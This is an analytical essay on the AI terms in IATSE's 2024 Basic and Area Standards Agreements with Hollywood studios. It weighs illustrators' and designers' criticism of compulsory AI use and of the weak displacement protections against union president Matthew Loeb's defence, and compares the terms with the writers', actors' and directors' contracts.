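# Criticism of the AI terms in IATSE's 2024 film and television contracts, and Matthew Loeb's defence of them

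## What do the 2024 contracts say about AI?

The International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE) represents behind-the-scenes entertainment workers in the United States and Canada, including camera crews, editors, costume designers, set painters, illustrators and lighting technicians. Its more than 170,000 members belong to branches called locals, each defined by a craft or a region, such as Local 700, the Motion Picture Editors Guild, and Local 800, the Art Directors Guild. Matthew Loeb, the international president, had led the union for 16 years when it began its 2024 contract talks with the Hollywood studios.

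Those talks produced two three-year contracts, which members ratified in July 2024. Each has a new article on AI, under which employers can require crew members to use the technology. Illustrators, designers, editors and outside commentators called the AI terms too weak or too vague, while Loeb and other union leaders defended them. Much of the argument depends on the exact wording of the terms.

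The other party to both contracts is the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). It bargains for studios, streaming services and production companies, among them Disney, Netflix, Warner Bros. Discovery and Amazon, as ABC News noted in *Hollywood crews, studios reach tentative contract deal*. The larger of the contracts, the Basic Agreement, covers roughly 45,000 workers in 13 mostly Los Angeles-based locals, by the count in IATSE's ratification statement. The Area Standards Agreement covers about 25,000 more in 23 locals elsewhere in the country, leaving out New York, San Francisco and Chicago. (Press reports at the time gave 50,000 and 20,000.)

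### Loeb's aims and the course of the talks

In February 2024, before bargaining began, Loeb described what he wanted to Gene Maddaus of Variety, in *IATSE Chief Matthew Loeb Talks Strike Threat, AI and Union Priorities*. He would not call AI a threat and said members "see it as a challenge". He accepted that it would be a tool, but said the union had to negotiate its use, and he thought the crafts "should be in control" of what their jobs had produced up to then. Actors had bargained over the use of their images, while Loeb worried about "erosion or potential erosion of our craft". Since AI affects a painter, a sound mixer and an editor in different ways, he wanted "umbrella protection that covers everyone". He also hoped that some of the efficiency gained from AI would ease the daily pressure on crews. At a rally in March he asked for "some of the spoils" of AI.

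Loeb had already ruled out extending the old contract beyond its expiry on July 31. He told Maddaus that the union would send out a strike vote if there was no deal by then. Actors and screenwriters had struck the year before, and many crew members were still out of work.

Talks were due to open on March 4. The 13 West Coast locals went first, each bargaining over its own craft's concerns, and by April, as those sessions were ending, Loeb was calling the mood "civil". The general talks were harder. A round in early June ended without agreement, and the two sides resumed in the last week of the month. They announced a tentative Basic Agreement on the night of Tuesday, June 25. A union source told the Los Angeles Times (*Hollywood crew members reach tentative deal with major studios*, 2024) that wages, pensions and health benefits were the last terms to be settled, so AI did not hold up the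 deal at the end. The Area Standards Agreement was still unsettled that night. By June 27 the directors' union, the DGA (2024), was congratulating IATSE on both agreements.

The union published a first summary over the following weekend and then the memorandum of agreement, which sets out every negotiated change. The finished Basic Agreement took much longer. Loeb's signature on IATSE's *Basic Agreement of 2024* is dated November 3, 2025, by which time the AI rules had been in force since August 4, 2024. The contract runs to July 31, 2027, and either side can call for new negotiations by giving written notice by May 1 of that year.

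The AI terms are in Article L of the Basic Agreement and an attached side letter. IATSE's Area Standards memorandum (2024) has a shorter side letter and an almost identical article that says "Employer" instead of "Producer". Quotations below are from the executed Basic Agreement unless another document is named.

### What counts as AI

The main term in Article L, "AI System", covers every machine-based system for which AI is "a core function". The article defines AI, roughly, as a machine's ability to apply analysis and logic to problems or tasks and to improve as it analyzes more data. A narrower term, machine learning, covers systems that develop their own algorithms from statistical patterns in training data. Deep learning is machine learning that uses many-layered artificial neural networks, and generative AI is machine learning that produces new content, such as text, video, audio, images,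 3D models or code. Any technology that fits the definitions counts, so a company cannot escape the article by giving generative AI or deep learning another name.

The negotiators also defined "Gen AI System" but never used the term again. The rules on using AI refer to AI Systems in general, so they cover much more than image generators and chatbots.

The contracts treat older tools separately. The parties acknowledged that studios have long used digital technologies, including "traditional AI" programmed for specific functions, and gave computer-generated imagery, visual effects and sound effects as examples. Studios may keep using these technologies "consistent with their historical practices".

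### What an employer may require

The central sentence states that a "Producer may require employees to use any AI System" or the output of such systems. The sentence before it confirms the employer's right to use new technologies, "including in connection with creative elements". Screenwriters, by contrast, won a right in 2023 to refuse AI.

When a producer assigns employees to work with an AI System, the union contract still covers them, whether they write prompts (the instructions a user gives a generative system) or oversee the system in some other way. They keep the same union wages, hours and benefits.

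Georgia Entertainment's *IATSE Agreement Clears the Way to Use Artificial Intelligence as a Tool* (2024), a digest of a Variety report on the union's first summary, makes the stronger claim that AI use "cannot be outsourced to non-union labor". Article L contains no such statement. It guarantees coverage to employees who do the work, and a later paragraph leaves the contract's scope unchanged. Elsewhere in the 2024 deal, employers agreed to notify the union in advance when they intend to subcontract covered work, according to IATSE's *2024 Summary of Basic Agreement Negotiations* (2024).

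A footnote covers crew members who bring their own AI. If the producer agrees to use an employee's system, the producer and employee "shall negotiate for reasonable reimbursement". The union's summary instead calls the payment "a kit rental fee". In film work, a kit rental is what a production pays for gear that a crew member owns, such as a sound recordist's equipment, and it can exceed the owner's costs, while reimbursement ordinarily means paying those costs back. Neither document sets an amount. The summary also omits the condition that the producer must first agree, which the Los Angeles Times article *What's in the new IATSE deal?* included.

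### The limit on prompts

One clause bars the producer from requiring an employee to provide prompts "in a manner that results in the displacement of any covered employee". A covered employee is anyone whose job falls under the contract, so the clause applies whether the prompts would displace the person writing them or a colleague.

The restriction applies only when the producer requires prompts "furnished by the employee in the performance of bargaining unit work" and displacement results. It does not cover every use of an AI System. The union's summary omits the quoted phrase. Article L does not define displacement, and the two sides of the later dispute read the word differently.

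The union spelled out only this AI term in its June 25 announcement. It said, in slightly different words, that no employee would have to provide prompts "in any manner that would result in the displacement of any covered employee".

### Company policies, consultation and liability

Crew members who use AI at work must follow the producer's policies on matters such as ethics, privacy, security and copyright. The producer must give employees these policies and send the international union any written ones. The producer can require employees to get its consent before using an AI system, and can reject a system or its output, including where the use might weaken a film's copyright or make the film harder to exploit commercially.

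If a producer requires an employee to use AI, whether for creative or administrative tasks, the employee can ask for a consultation about that decision. This right applies only "provided that the requirements of production allow time for the consultation", a condition that the union's summary omits. Article L sets no procedure for the consultation and does not let the employee veto the decision afterwards.

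The producer also takes on legal risk. If someone brings a claim over an AI System or its output, for copyright infringement, say, the producer must indemnify the employee: provide a legal defense and cover liability and necessary costs. The work must fall within the scope of the employee's job, and further conditions apply:

- The employee's gross negligence or willful misconduct did not cause the harm, even in part.
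- The employee kept to the policies that the producer had disclosed, and told the producer about the use of AI.
- The employee or the union notifies the producer immediately on learning of a claim and hands over every document received.
- The employee cooperates fully in the defense, including by attending hearings and trials.

The producer must add the employee to its errors and omissions insurance, if it has any, which protects a production against claims such as infringement. The union's summary mentions only the exception for gross negligence and willful misconduct. It doesn't mention that a crew member who uses a chatbot without telling the producer can also lose the protection.

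### Scanning

The last paragraph of Article L covers digital copies of people's faces, bodies and voices. Nobody may scan an employee's "visual or vocal likeness for use in a motion picture" without the employee's consent. The producer must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. Consent must be clear and conspicuous, either in a separate signed document or in a contract clause that the employee signs or initials separately. The union receives a copy of the form before employees do.

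An employer cannot make consent to a scan a condition of employment, and the consent form must say so. The actors' 2023 contract had no such statement, and the Los Angeles Times called the omission controversial. The IATSE clause applies to any scan for use in a motion picture, whatever software the studio runs afterwards, though the newspaper described it more narrowly as covering scans "for AI purposes".

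### Training and meetings

The parties named work training as "the preferred method of addressing impact resulting from new technologies". They agreed to set up a joint committee that would meet within 90 days of ratification and design programs to teach people the AI Systems used in their present job and to prepare them for a different job under the contracts. It is unclear who pays for the training, because the memorandum had only a bracketed note where the funding clause should be, "Discussion of funding mechanism for training through IATTF and CSATF", which are two industry training funds. The executed contract of November 2025 still has the same note.

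The contracts provide for two series of meetings, both held at the international union's request. At the industry-wide meetings, held at least twice a year, the parties review how producers use AI and intend to use it, but only "to the extent that such information has been made publicly available". Studios therefore don't have to disclose anything at these meetings that isn't already public.

The quarterly meetings, each with a single company, go further. Each producer must identify "any significant emerging technologies utilizing AI Systems" that it uses or intends to use in production and that may affect people covered by the contracts. In exchange, the union accepted limits on who receives this information. It may send at most eight representatives, who must come from the bargaining units that the agenda concerns and must each sign a confidentiality agreement. Ordinary members would therefore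 not learn the details of a studio's unannounced plans from these meetings.

Either kind of meeting can cover effects on jobs, safety around AI-controlled vehicles and robots, efforts against bias, and retraining for experienced workers.

### Enforcement

If the union believes that a producer has broken Article L, the claim can go to arbitration, where a neutral outsider decides it. The arbitrator can grant any remedy except injunctive relief, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. The terms also specify that "the arbitrator shall have no authority to prohibit or restrict the use" of an AI System or its output.

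Suppose a studio made an editor write prompts that caused an assistant editor to lose a job, and an arbitrator found that this broke the rule on displacement. The arbitrator could award the assistant money, but the studio could keep using the system.

### Bargaining over effects, and the older rights

The side letter, from AMPTP president Gregory Hessinger to Loeb, adds a duty that Article L lacks. When the union asks, a producer must bargain, as far as the law requires, over "any impact" that its use of AI has on employees under the contract. American labor lawyers call this effects bargaining. The employer decides whether to adopt the technology, and the union bargains over the consequences for workers, such as severance, transfers or retraining. The duty depends on the union's request, although the Los Angeles Times described a duty to negotiate any time an employer plans to bring in AI.

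Many West Coast locals have long had "Technological Change" clauses in their own contracts. The side letter also confirms that these clauses apply when a producer introduces an AI System, and it extends them to the locals that never had one. Article 43 of AMPTP's 2024 Videotape Agreement, a supplement to the Basic Agreement, is one such clause. It refers to a 1965 memorandum and to identical clauses in other unions' contracts.

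Under Article 43, if a worker loses a job to a technological change, has at least one "qualified year" with the producer and could be retrained for an available job, the producer "agrees to endeavor to retrain such person" at its own expense. Otherwise, a permanently displaced worker can apply in writing within 30 days for displacement pay. This is one week's pay for one or two qualified years, one and a half weeks' for three, two for four, three for five and five for ten. After ten years, every two further years add a week, up to a maximum of ten weeks' pay at 20 years.

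This payment comes on top of ordinary severance. Workers who take the money come off that producer's hiring roster. Workers get nothing if they turn down retraining for a job at the same pay or better, if the producer offers them a job that pays at least as much, or if they accept any other job with the producer. The 2024 deal reduced the work needed for a qualified year, for severance purposes, from 200 days to 170, and raised severance by a quarter for people with 12 or more qualified years.

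Article 43 also allows either side to seek a new pay rate when technology materially changes a job or the skills it needs, and to go to arbitration if they cannot agree. An arbitrator's award cannot affect the producer's "right to make technological changes", so the limit on arbitrators in Article L has a precedent in the older language.

Much of this does not apply to experiments. A producer may try out an AI System with union crew "under operating conditions" to find out whether it is feasible or works well enough, and may test it on "a temporary basis". Under the Basic Agreement's side letter, such a trial is not a technological change and creates no obligations beyond those in Article L. The union's summary refers only to "very limited exceptions" to the duty to negotiate. Article 43 also exempts experiments, but only until union workers operate the new technology without supervision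 by the engineers who developed it. The AI side letter has no such cut-off and sets no time limit for "temporary".

Crews under the Area Standards Agreement have fewer protections. Their side letter includes the duty to negotiate over effects but suspends it during experiments. Only the Basic Agreement's letter includes the paragraphs on technological change, which provide a route to retraining and displacement pay.

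## Should crew members have won the right to refuse AI?

Two groups inside Local 800, the Art Directors Guild, campaigned against the contract because of its AI terms. They objected that a producer could make designers and illustrators use AI, even though screenwriters had won a right to refuse it less than a year earlier.

On July 13, 2024, the day before voting opened, members of the Art Directors Guild's Set Designers Council released a memo calling for a no vote. They compared the deal with what writers and actors had won after their 2023 strikes. TheWrap's *These IATSE Artists Are Voting ‘No’ on Their Next Contract* quotes the memo as saying that actors could "choose to be replicated or not", while designers had won nothing to protect "our individual processes". The World Socialist Web Site, which itself urged crews to reject the deal, published longer extracts. In these, the council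 members describe AI as a technology meant to "learn from and ultimately replace us", and list art direction, set design, illustration, graphic arts and some model making among the unprotected crafts. IATSE's representatives told TheWrap that the guild had not authorized the memo for official release.

Eight council members of the local's Illustration and Matte Artists craft signed a second statement, which appeared on social media before voting closed on July 17 and also recommended a no vote. Three of them had already spoken to TheWrap. Neither group spoke for Local 800 as a whole.

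Several designers also objected under their own names. Matthew Cunningham, an industrial designer who has worked on vehicles for films such as "Aquaman", said, "At least the writers have the ability to refuse these AI systems." The AI provisions looked to him as if the employers had written them and the union had signed "without any pushback". The concept artist Karla Ortiz wrote that the studios "fought to be able to force IATSE members" to use AI models that would displace their colleagues and weaken the union.

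*Will AI upend white-collar work?* (Scheiber, 2024), a New York Times article, quoted a narrower objection from Christopher Glass, a production designer. Glass questioned why the contract had to mention compulsory use at all, saying, "I don't think it's necessary to say that." If the contract had left the matter open, studios would probably still have assigned AI tools, as they assign other software, but the union could have disputed individual cases. The explicit wording makes that much harder.

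Zach Berger, the lead creature designer on "Avatar: The Way of Water", served on an Art Directors Guild task force that wrote AI proposals for the negotiations. Berger said the proposals accepted the spread of AI while trying to protect members' jobs, and complained that none of them appeared in the deal. Berger wanted at least "protections that match the WGA" (the Writers Guild of America), and called illustrators "the canary in the coal mine" for other crafts.

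Three people familiar with the preparations told TheWrap that task forces in the locals had drawn up proposals similar to the writers' terms. None of them could say at what stage the proposals were dropped.

### What the writers won

The writers' right to refuse AI is narrower than some of the designers' remarks suggest. Under Article 72 of the 2023 contract, set out in a memorandum from the WGA (2023), a company may not require a writer "as a condition of employment" to use a generative AI program that produces the kind of text the contract covers. The company can still require other generative programs, such as one that checks for plagiarism. Writers who want to use AI need the company's consent.

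A studio can also give a writer an AI-generated script and order a rewrite. The contract protects the writer's pay and credit in that situation, but TheWrap's article overstated it by describing writers as protected from having to adapt AI material. The studio must disclose that the script came from AI. It must then pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, rather than the lower rewrite fee, plus the supplement due when a writer starts with no assigned material. The AI draft does not count as source material when the writing credit is decided.

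This would be hard to copy in an art department. A screenwriter can earn a set minimum for a script, but crew members are paid for their time. Suppose a producer generates 50 images of a spaceship and hands them to an illustrator to clean up. The illustrator has written no prompts, so a right modeled on the writers' would not have applied, and a job that once paid a month's wages might now pay only a week's. The writers were also protected by rules on minimum staffing and length of employment, which, as Scheiber noted, the IATSE contract lacks.

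The WGA's April 2026 memorandum renews the writers' right to refuse AI, and its only change to Article 72 concerns training (WGA, 2026). A company that is paid to license scripts to an unaffiliated firm for training a commercial, publicly available AI system must notify the guild and, if asked, discuss the license. The clause does not cover a studio that trains its own system.

The WGA (2026) announced that members approved the contract on April 24, 2026, by 4,282 votes to 456. The contract runs until May 1, 2030. On its guidance page, *Artificial Intelligence* (updated in November 2026), the guild still tells writers that a company cannot make them use AI software when they write.

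### What the actors and directors won

The comparison with actors is looser. The AI terms in the 2023 contract of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, dealt mainly with digital replicas of real performers, which generally required the performer's consent. IATSE members won a similar rule in 2024 that nobody may scan their faces or voices for a film without their permission. But the set designers wanted protection for their working methods, and the actors' rules on replicas offer no model for that.

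The actors' 2023 contract allowed "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that resemble no identifiable actor, as long as the producer notified the union and bargained over their use. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), many members, including Justine Bateman, who had served on the union's national board, opposed the deal for that reason.

SAG-AFTRA tightened these rules in the four-year contract that its members ratified in June 2026. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the changes, including these:

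- Producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value", compared with what a digital replica of a real actor could do.
- If a producer breaks the rules on synthetic performers, the union can seek damages in arbitration that exceed what an actor would have earned in the role.
- Producers may not use an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work.
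- For films that start shooting from July 2027, producers need an actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica. The 2023 contract let them do this without asking.
- Producers must tell the union about licenses for AI training, on much the same terms as for writers.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that union leaders expect the new terms to keep the use of AI actors minimal. The value test would interest an illustrator most, because it applies when a studio wants to replace human work with something generated. IATSE and the studios acknowledged "the importance of human contributions in motion pictures" in their 2024 contracts, but they set no such test.

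The crews' terms were closest to those of the directors, who settled in 2023 without a strike. In *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, Reynolds called the directors' deal simpler and less protective than the writers'. Studios must consult directors before using generative AI in connection with creative elements, but directors do not make the final decision. The deal also states that directors' duties must be assigned to a person. Of the three unions that bargained in 2023, only the writers won a right not to operate generative AI tools.

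### Does keeping the work require compulsory use?

Loeb told the critics that members had to take up AI work or lose it. He and other leaders took questions at an online town hall on July 13, the day the set designers' memo came out. The session lasted nearly three hours, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *IATSE Members Press Leaders on AI Deal Terms* (2024), which is based on a Variety report.

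Scheiber obtained a recording of a town hall from a union member. In it, Loeb said that "if an AI job comes near your craft", members should "make ourselves the experts", because that was how "we're going to keep our jurisdiction, keep people gainfully employed". Jurisdiction here means the kinds of work that a union has a contractual right to have its members do. (Scheiber's article also reports that Loeb told members to embrace such work, but "embrace" is Scheiber's paraphrase.)

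Cathy Repola, who led Local 700, the Motion Picture Editors Guild, wrote in a July 8 email to members that the deal confirmed that members who perform or oversee AI work remain under the union's jurisdiction.

Union insiders told TheWrap that when computer-generated visual effects arrived, the work went to a new and largely non-union workforce, which has only recently begun to organize. They said the 2024 contract would stop studios from using AI to create another non-union workforce.

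This is a good argument for bringing AI work under the contract, but a weak one for making it compulsory. The contract covers AI work in one sentence and requires it in another, and the union could have had the coverage without the requirement, as the writers did. Under their contract, if a writer chooses to use AI with the company's consent, the result still counts as the writer's own work. The visual effects precedent doesn't support compulsion either, since the insiders did not claim that studios had gone outside the union because its members refused to use computers.

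Loeb's warning is a stronger argument against a boycott than against an individual right to refuse. If every illustrator turned down AI work, a producer would look for someone outside the union, but if only some did, the producer could give the job to a willing colleague. A small department may have no such colleague, for example when a production's only storyboard artist refuses. To keep the work in the union in that case, the contract would also have to reserve it for members.

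The union says the contracts already restrict who can use AI. According to a union insider, "employee" in the AI article means a member of the local whose jurisdiction covers the work, so only an Art Directors Guild member could use an AI system for concept design. This reading is based on the union's on-the-record conversations with the studios' negotiators, which it could use as evidence in a dispute. The concept designer Phil Saunders, whose work includes Iron Man's suits, was unconvinced: "if it's not in the language, it doesn't exist." Saunders expected producers to generate the look of a film themselves before they had even hired an art department, and making illustrators use AI would not prevent that.

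Saunders also doubted that members could become "the experts" in any useful sense. Saunders said that each new technology in more than 30 years had been a complex system that expanded Saunders's skills, but that generative AI was "nothing like CGI": "My 11-year-old can type in a prompt as well as I could." Similarly, a veteran sound editor told Scheiber that noise-removal software introduced about 15 years earlier had still needed a trained ear, but newer generative programs let someone with almost no training get much the same result.

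If they are right, expertise will do little to help crews keep the work. But a right to refuse would be weak for the same reason, since an artist who says no would be easy to replace. Film crews also move from job to job, so a producer can just not rehire someone who refuses. The World Socialist Web Site made this point about the IATSE contract's limit on prompts, writing that nobody would be "forced" to do anything unless they wanted to keep working in the industry, and it applies to a right to refuse as well.

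### Could the right have covered only some crafts?

Repola and other leaders also argued that a sweeping ban was less practical for IATSE than for the writers, because IATSE's contract covers dozens of crafts and has to set rules for concept artists as well as grips, makeup artists and camera operators.

A blanket right to refuse AI could have been too broad, because the contract's definition of an AI System might cover a camera's autofocus or a scheduling program. The writers' clause is narrower and applies only to programs that generate the writers' own product. An equivalent for Local 800 might have barred producers from requiring an illustrator to use a program that generates illustrations, without affecting grips.

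The negotiators could have built such a clause on their unused definition of "Gen AI System", and the West Coast locals' separate craft talks were an obvious place to raise it. Loeb's aim of protecting every craft alike was reasonable for a union president, since editors might have asked why illustrators had a special right and they did not. But the number of crafts did not force the union to take that approach.

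### Did the crews have the leverage?

The leadership's best argument was that it could not have won the right. Repola told members at a town hall, "We cannot defy it or attempt to prohibit its use," and added that IATSE's crafts lacked the writers' leverage. If the whole bargaining unit refused to use AI, Repola said, productions "wouldn't be made here in this country".

The writers had struck for 148 days, whereas IATSE has never held a national strike and did not hold a strike authorization vote in 2024. Work was also scarce. That July, the research company ProdPro reported 40 percent fewer US productions than in 2022. According to Scheiber, some labor experts believed IATSE's AI terms might be the best available in such a downturn. Scheiber also found little appetite for a strike, even among members worried about AI.

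Repola's warning about production moving abroad is less convincing as a reply to Local 800. It concerns a refusal by the entire workforce, while Berger was asking for terms like the writers', under which any individual may still use AI. Studios have worked under those terms since 2023 and have agreed to keep them until 2030. An individual right for a few design crafts seems unlikely to decide where a film is shot. Studios might still have been less willing to give crews the same clause, because they can hire a crew in another country more easily than they can do without American writers.

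It is also unclear from public accounts whether IATSE's negotiators asked the studios for a right to refuse AI. If they did and the studios rejected it, the leverage argument is strong. If they dropped the task forces' proposals before the talks, nobody found out what the union would have had to concede for a narrow version.

The closest thing to a second attempt came later in 2024, when the Animation Guild, an IATSE local that negotiates separately, bargained with the studios. Its nearly 6,000 members included artists, character designers, writers and directors, so it did not have to accommodate grips and makeup artists. AI protections were a top priority, but *3 Animation Guild Leaders to Vote Against New Contract* reports that the guild's contract did not let animators opt out of using generative AI. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Joey Clift, a member of the negotiating committee,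 said they had "fought tooth and nail" for a few small protections. The guild's board defended the contract as one that "balances progress with leverage", in a message quoted in TheWrap's *Animation Guild Executive Board Defends Hollywood Deal Amid Frustrations From Committee Members*.

This suggests that limited leverage was a bigger obstacle than the number of crafts. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the deal that the animators' parent union had just made influenced their own talks. Brandon Jarratt, a member of the guild's board and of its AI task force, had recognized the problem before the talks started. "That's the challenge of pattern bargaining," he told Scheiber, referring to the way one union's settlement sets the terms for the next.

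## Do the clauses on displacement and consultation protect jobs?

Crew members who cannot refuse AI must rely on the contract's other terms to protect their work. Critics objected most to the displacement rule, the only AI term that bars producers from doing something because it would take work away from a crew member.

### Ten illustrators become two

Phil Saunders, the concept designer, told TheWrap that the limit on prompts would be unenforceable. He gave the example of work that would once have taken 10 illustrators three months and might now take two illustrators three weeks. That would cut the paid work from about 130 weeks to six, or by 95 percent, without the producer dismissing anyone. Eight of the illustrators would never be hired, and the other two would work under the union contract for union wages.

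The Art Directors Guild has no minimum staffing rule, so it could not object to the size of the department. "The displacement doesn't come from the prompts," Saunders said. Studios want AI because it lets them hire fewer people to begin with.

To win a case like this, the union would have to persuade an arbitrator that the eight were "covered employees" even though no producer had employed them, and that the producer would have hired them if the other two had not written prompts. Article L does not define displacement, so an arbitrator could read the word that broadly, but the evidence would be hard to find. A returning television series might offer some, since the union could compare this season's art department with the last one, but a one-off film has no earlier department to compare.

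Getting hired would not protect the eight for long either. Under Article XLIV of IATSE's Basic Agreement, a producer guarantees employment by the day or week unless a longer term is in writing, and may replace an employee once that period ends. A producer could hire five illustrators, keep two after the first week, and argue that the other three had reached the end of their guarantee.

AI can also reduce the number of days an editor works without eliminating the job. Thomas R. Moore, a television picture editor, usually spends about a week and a half on the first cut of an episode and two to three weeks on revisions. In Scheiber's New York Times article, which Artdaily republished, Moore predicted that an AI first cut could "eliminate one-third of our workdays". An editor who makes $150,000 a year would then lose roughly $50,000, but an arbitrator probably would not call that editor displaced.

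Ivy Kagan Bierman, who chairs the entertainment labor practice at the law firm Loeb & Loeb (not to be confused with Matthew Loeb, the union's president), had a much higher opinion of the clause. While the deal was still tentative, she told IndieWire that it was "thought through, I think, at a deeper level", apparently compared with the other guilds' terms. She said the clause stops a producer from using AI to displace employees and from making one employee displace another.

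The contract contains only the second half of that. It does not stop a producer from shrinking a department in other ways, such as buying finished images or having an executive write the prompts.

Bierman appears to advise employers. In Loeb & Loeb's *Navigating Guild and Union AI Positions* (2026), she urges companies making decisions about AI to consider union terms "to avoid grievances and arbitration". Her praise therefore doesn't come from a union supporter, but a clause that an employers' adviser considers well drafted may still do little for crews. In the same post she writes that some companies are "strategically using AI to cut labor costs", which is what Saunders expected.

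The clause is most useful when a producer tells one crew member to do another's job. The Motion Picture Editors Guild's *Emerging Technologies*, an undated set of answers for members, says that an employer cannot assign an employee another job classification's work even if an AI tool makes it possible, because the prompts would displace someone. A picture editor could object, for example, to generating dialogue that would normally be a sound editor's work. The union would need to show whose work it was, which is easier than showing how many people a producer would otherwise have hired.

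An arbitrator might disagree with the guild. Article XXXVI of the Basic Agreement reaffirms a "past practice of assistance" among crafts, and a producer could describe a picture editor's work on temporary dialogue as ordinary assistance of that kind.

For most claims other than unpaid wages or severance, the union also has only 60 days to file, counted from the event or from when it could reasonably have learned of it, and never more than a year. An illustrator who was never called because a studio used AI instead may not find out until the film is in theaters. The contract excludes disputes over "technological changes" from its faster, cheaper form of arbitration, and a displacement claim might well count as such a dispute.

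A staffing minimum would avoid most of these problems, because the union would only have to count workers. Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, a Duke University technology policy blog series, calls such minimums "the most meaningful mechanism for protecting against job loss" and urges IATSE to demand them in 2027. The Animation Guild, an IATSE local, already won staffing minimums in its 2024 contract, according to Cartoon Brew, though only for writers. A minimum for illustrators would be harder to write. The number of episodes in a season roughly indicates how many writers a show needs, but one film may need 20 concept artists and another none.

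### Designs made before the crew arrives

Saunders thought producers had a strong motive to design films with AI before hiring an art department. He called it a "huge, huge, huge cost savings" and did not believe its omission from the contract was an accident. Union insiders' only answer was that "employee" meant a member of the relevant local, an interpretation based on statements made in bargaining.

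The contract partly supports them. Article II requires people whom a producer hires in Los Angeles County for work in a covered craft to join IATSE and the appropriate local by the 30th day after they start, though paying the fees and dues is enough. An outsider hired there to generate concept art for several months would have to join, but one hired for three weeks could finish before the requirement applied.

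Saunders, however, worried about producers who write the prompts themselves. The disputed sentence covers employees "assigned to utilize an AI System", and however "employee" is defined, a producer or director experimenting alone has not been assigned to use one. Article L does not change the contract's coverage, so the union would have to show that making such images was already its members' work.

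Statements made in bargaining can help answer a question like this, but they do not have the force of the contract. American labor arbitrators generally start with the written words and apply them if they are clear. If the words could reasonably mean two things, arbitrators turn to bargaining history, such as each side's proposals and the negotiators' notes and testimony. They give little weight to what the union's negotiators privately understood, and the most weight to a statement that one side made openly, the other accepted or did not dispute, and someone wrote down.

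So Saunders went too far in saying that a term outside the contract language doesn't exist, but he was right to want it in writing. TheWrap's account quotes none of the statements, so their strength is hard to judge. The parties also could have added a note on "employee" to Article L, but did not. They had recorded bargaining history in the contract before, in a footnote on internet distribution that begins "As bargaining history" and describes the licensing arrangement on which they modeled a payment rule.

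Arbitrators under the Basic Agreement cannot decide "jurisdictional disputes", meaning disputes over which group of workers is entitled to a job. If the union argued that only Local 800's members were allowed to use an image generator for concept design, a producer could object that this was a jurisdictional dispute and that the arbitrator therefore could not decide it.

### Training AI on members' work

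In her July 8, 2024 email to the Editors Guild, Cathy Repola acknowledged that many members feared a producer would use their "timelines, project files, concept art" and other creative work to train AI models. According to Italy Meets Hollywood, she assured them that the union had won protections against studios exploiting AI prompts.

That does not address the fear about training, because prompts go to a finished system, while training uses existing work to build or improve one. Article L mentions training data only in its definition of machine learning, and none of its rules restricts what a studio may use to train AI. The consent rule for scans protects a crew member's face and voice, but not a set drawing or an edited sequence.

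The Motion Picture Editors Guild's answers define a prompt broadly, as any input meant to direct or influence an AI system's response, including video, audio and metadata. Even if an arbitrator accepted that definition, the clause would apply only when a producer required an employee to provide the material and someone lost work as a result. A studio that already has the project files on its servers doesn't need to ask the editor for them.

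Copyright is unlikely to stop studios from training AI on their crews' work, because film companies normally own what their crews make for them. Hannan suggests that intellectual property rights may keep some crew members' work out of training data, but these rights mainly help a studio stop other companies from using the work. Matthew Cunningham, the industrial designer, expected AI systems to go on absorbing artists' "styles and artistic identities", and nothing in the 2024 terms prevents that. Repola's email was accurate about prompts, but a member who read it as a promise about training would have been mistaken.

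### Consultation, meetings and retraining

*AI Terms Remain Vague as IATSE Releases Its Tentative Basic Agreement Summary* appeared in Variety at least a week before the full memorandum was due. Variety could not tell from the summary what job protection members would get, and IATSE did not respond when asked to clarify some points. The article also cited a survey by the research company NRG in which 54 percent of creative professionals expected AI to reduce job opportunities and only 14 percent thought there were "plenty" of AI training resources.

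The memorandum addressed part of this criticism, but it did not define displacement or settle the money for training. Those two terms mattered most to someone about to lose a job, and it was still fair to call them "vague".

After the memorandum, critics still objected that many of the terms only require people to talk. Scheiber wrote that these terms do not commit the studios to anything concrete, "like preserving a certain number of jobs". The World Socialist Web Site called them "dust thrown in the workers' eyes" and expected nothing from meetings between huge companies and unions that had, in its view, already given in. An IATSE spokesperson told Scheiber that employment depended on many economic factors besides AI, and that regular meetings with individual studios were a way to develop policy further.

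Consultation is the weakest of these terms. Bierman said in Loeb & Loeb's *Two Words in the New DGA Contract Have Some Members Worried* (2023), which concerns the directors' deal, that the industry expects "meaningful consultation, not just a notice". If an arbitrator took the same view of IATSE's contract, a producer could not satisfy the requirement with a one-line email. But a tight schedule can rule out consultation, and the requirement covers only the decision to make a particular employee use AI. In Saunders's example, only the two of the ten illustrators who have jobs could ask to be consulted.

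Bargaining over the effects of AI is a stronger obligation, because a producer that refuses to bargain when the law requires it can face legal action. But American labor law requires an employer only to bargain in good faith, not to agree, so the union could ask for severance or a minimum crew and get neither.

Members gained more than the "essentially nothing" that the World Socialist Web Site claimed. The promise to defend employees against lawsuits over AI is concrete, and the union's editors had pushed for it. Asher Pink, co-chair of the Editors Guild's Emerging Technology Committee, said in the guild magazine article *Facing the Future* that it "protects us from being the fall guy for reckless use of emerging tech". The West Coast locals' displacement pay is also a real, though modest, obligation, but neither provision stops employers from cutting jobs.

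The best evidence for the union's approach comes from outside the formal meetings. Pink's committee, which the guild set up in 2022, has met executives and engineers from Flawless, a company whose software alters actors' lip movements to match new dialogue. Catoline reports that the guild was planning a class on the software and that "Vubbing Editor", a name for someone who does this work, could become part of the sound editors' classification. If so, talks with a technology company would have brought new work under the contract. The change would not restore other work lost to AI or resolve Saunders's doubts about the value of retraining.

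### Enforcement and union work since 2024

At the July 2024 town hall, IATSE's leaders asked members to report their experiences with AI so that the union could use them in later negotiations. The Motion Picture Editors Guild now has an online form for this. The guild asks members to report every AI system or other new tool the first time they use it on a project, and to name the production, the employer and the software. It also asks about "scope creep", which happens when new technology leads an employer to give someone another department's work.

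Members can report anonymously, which matters because they depend on being rehired. Anonymous reports are good for spotting patterns but less useful for a formal claim, because in the first step of a grievance the union must cite the contract sections, dates and facts, and name the people affected if it knows them.

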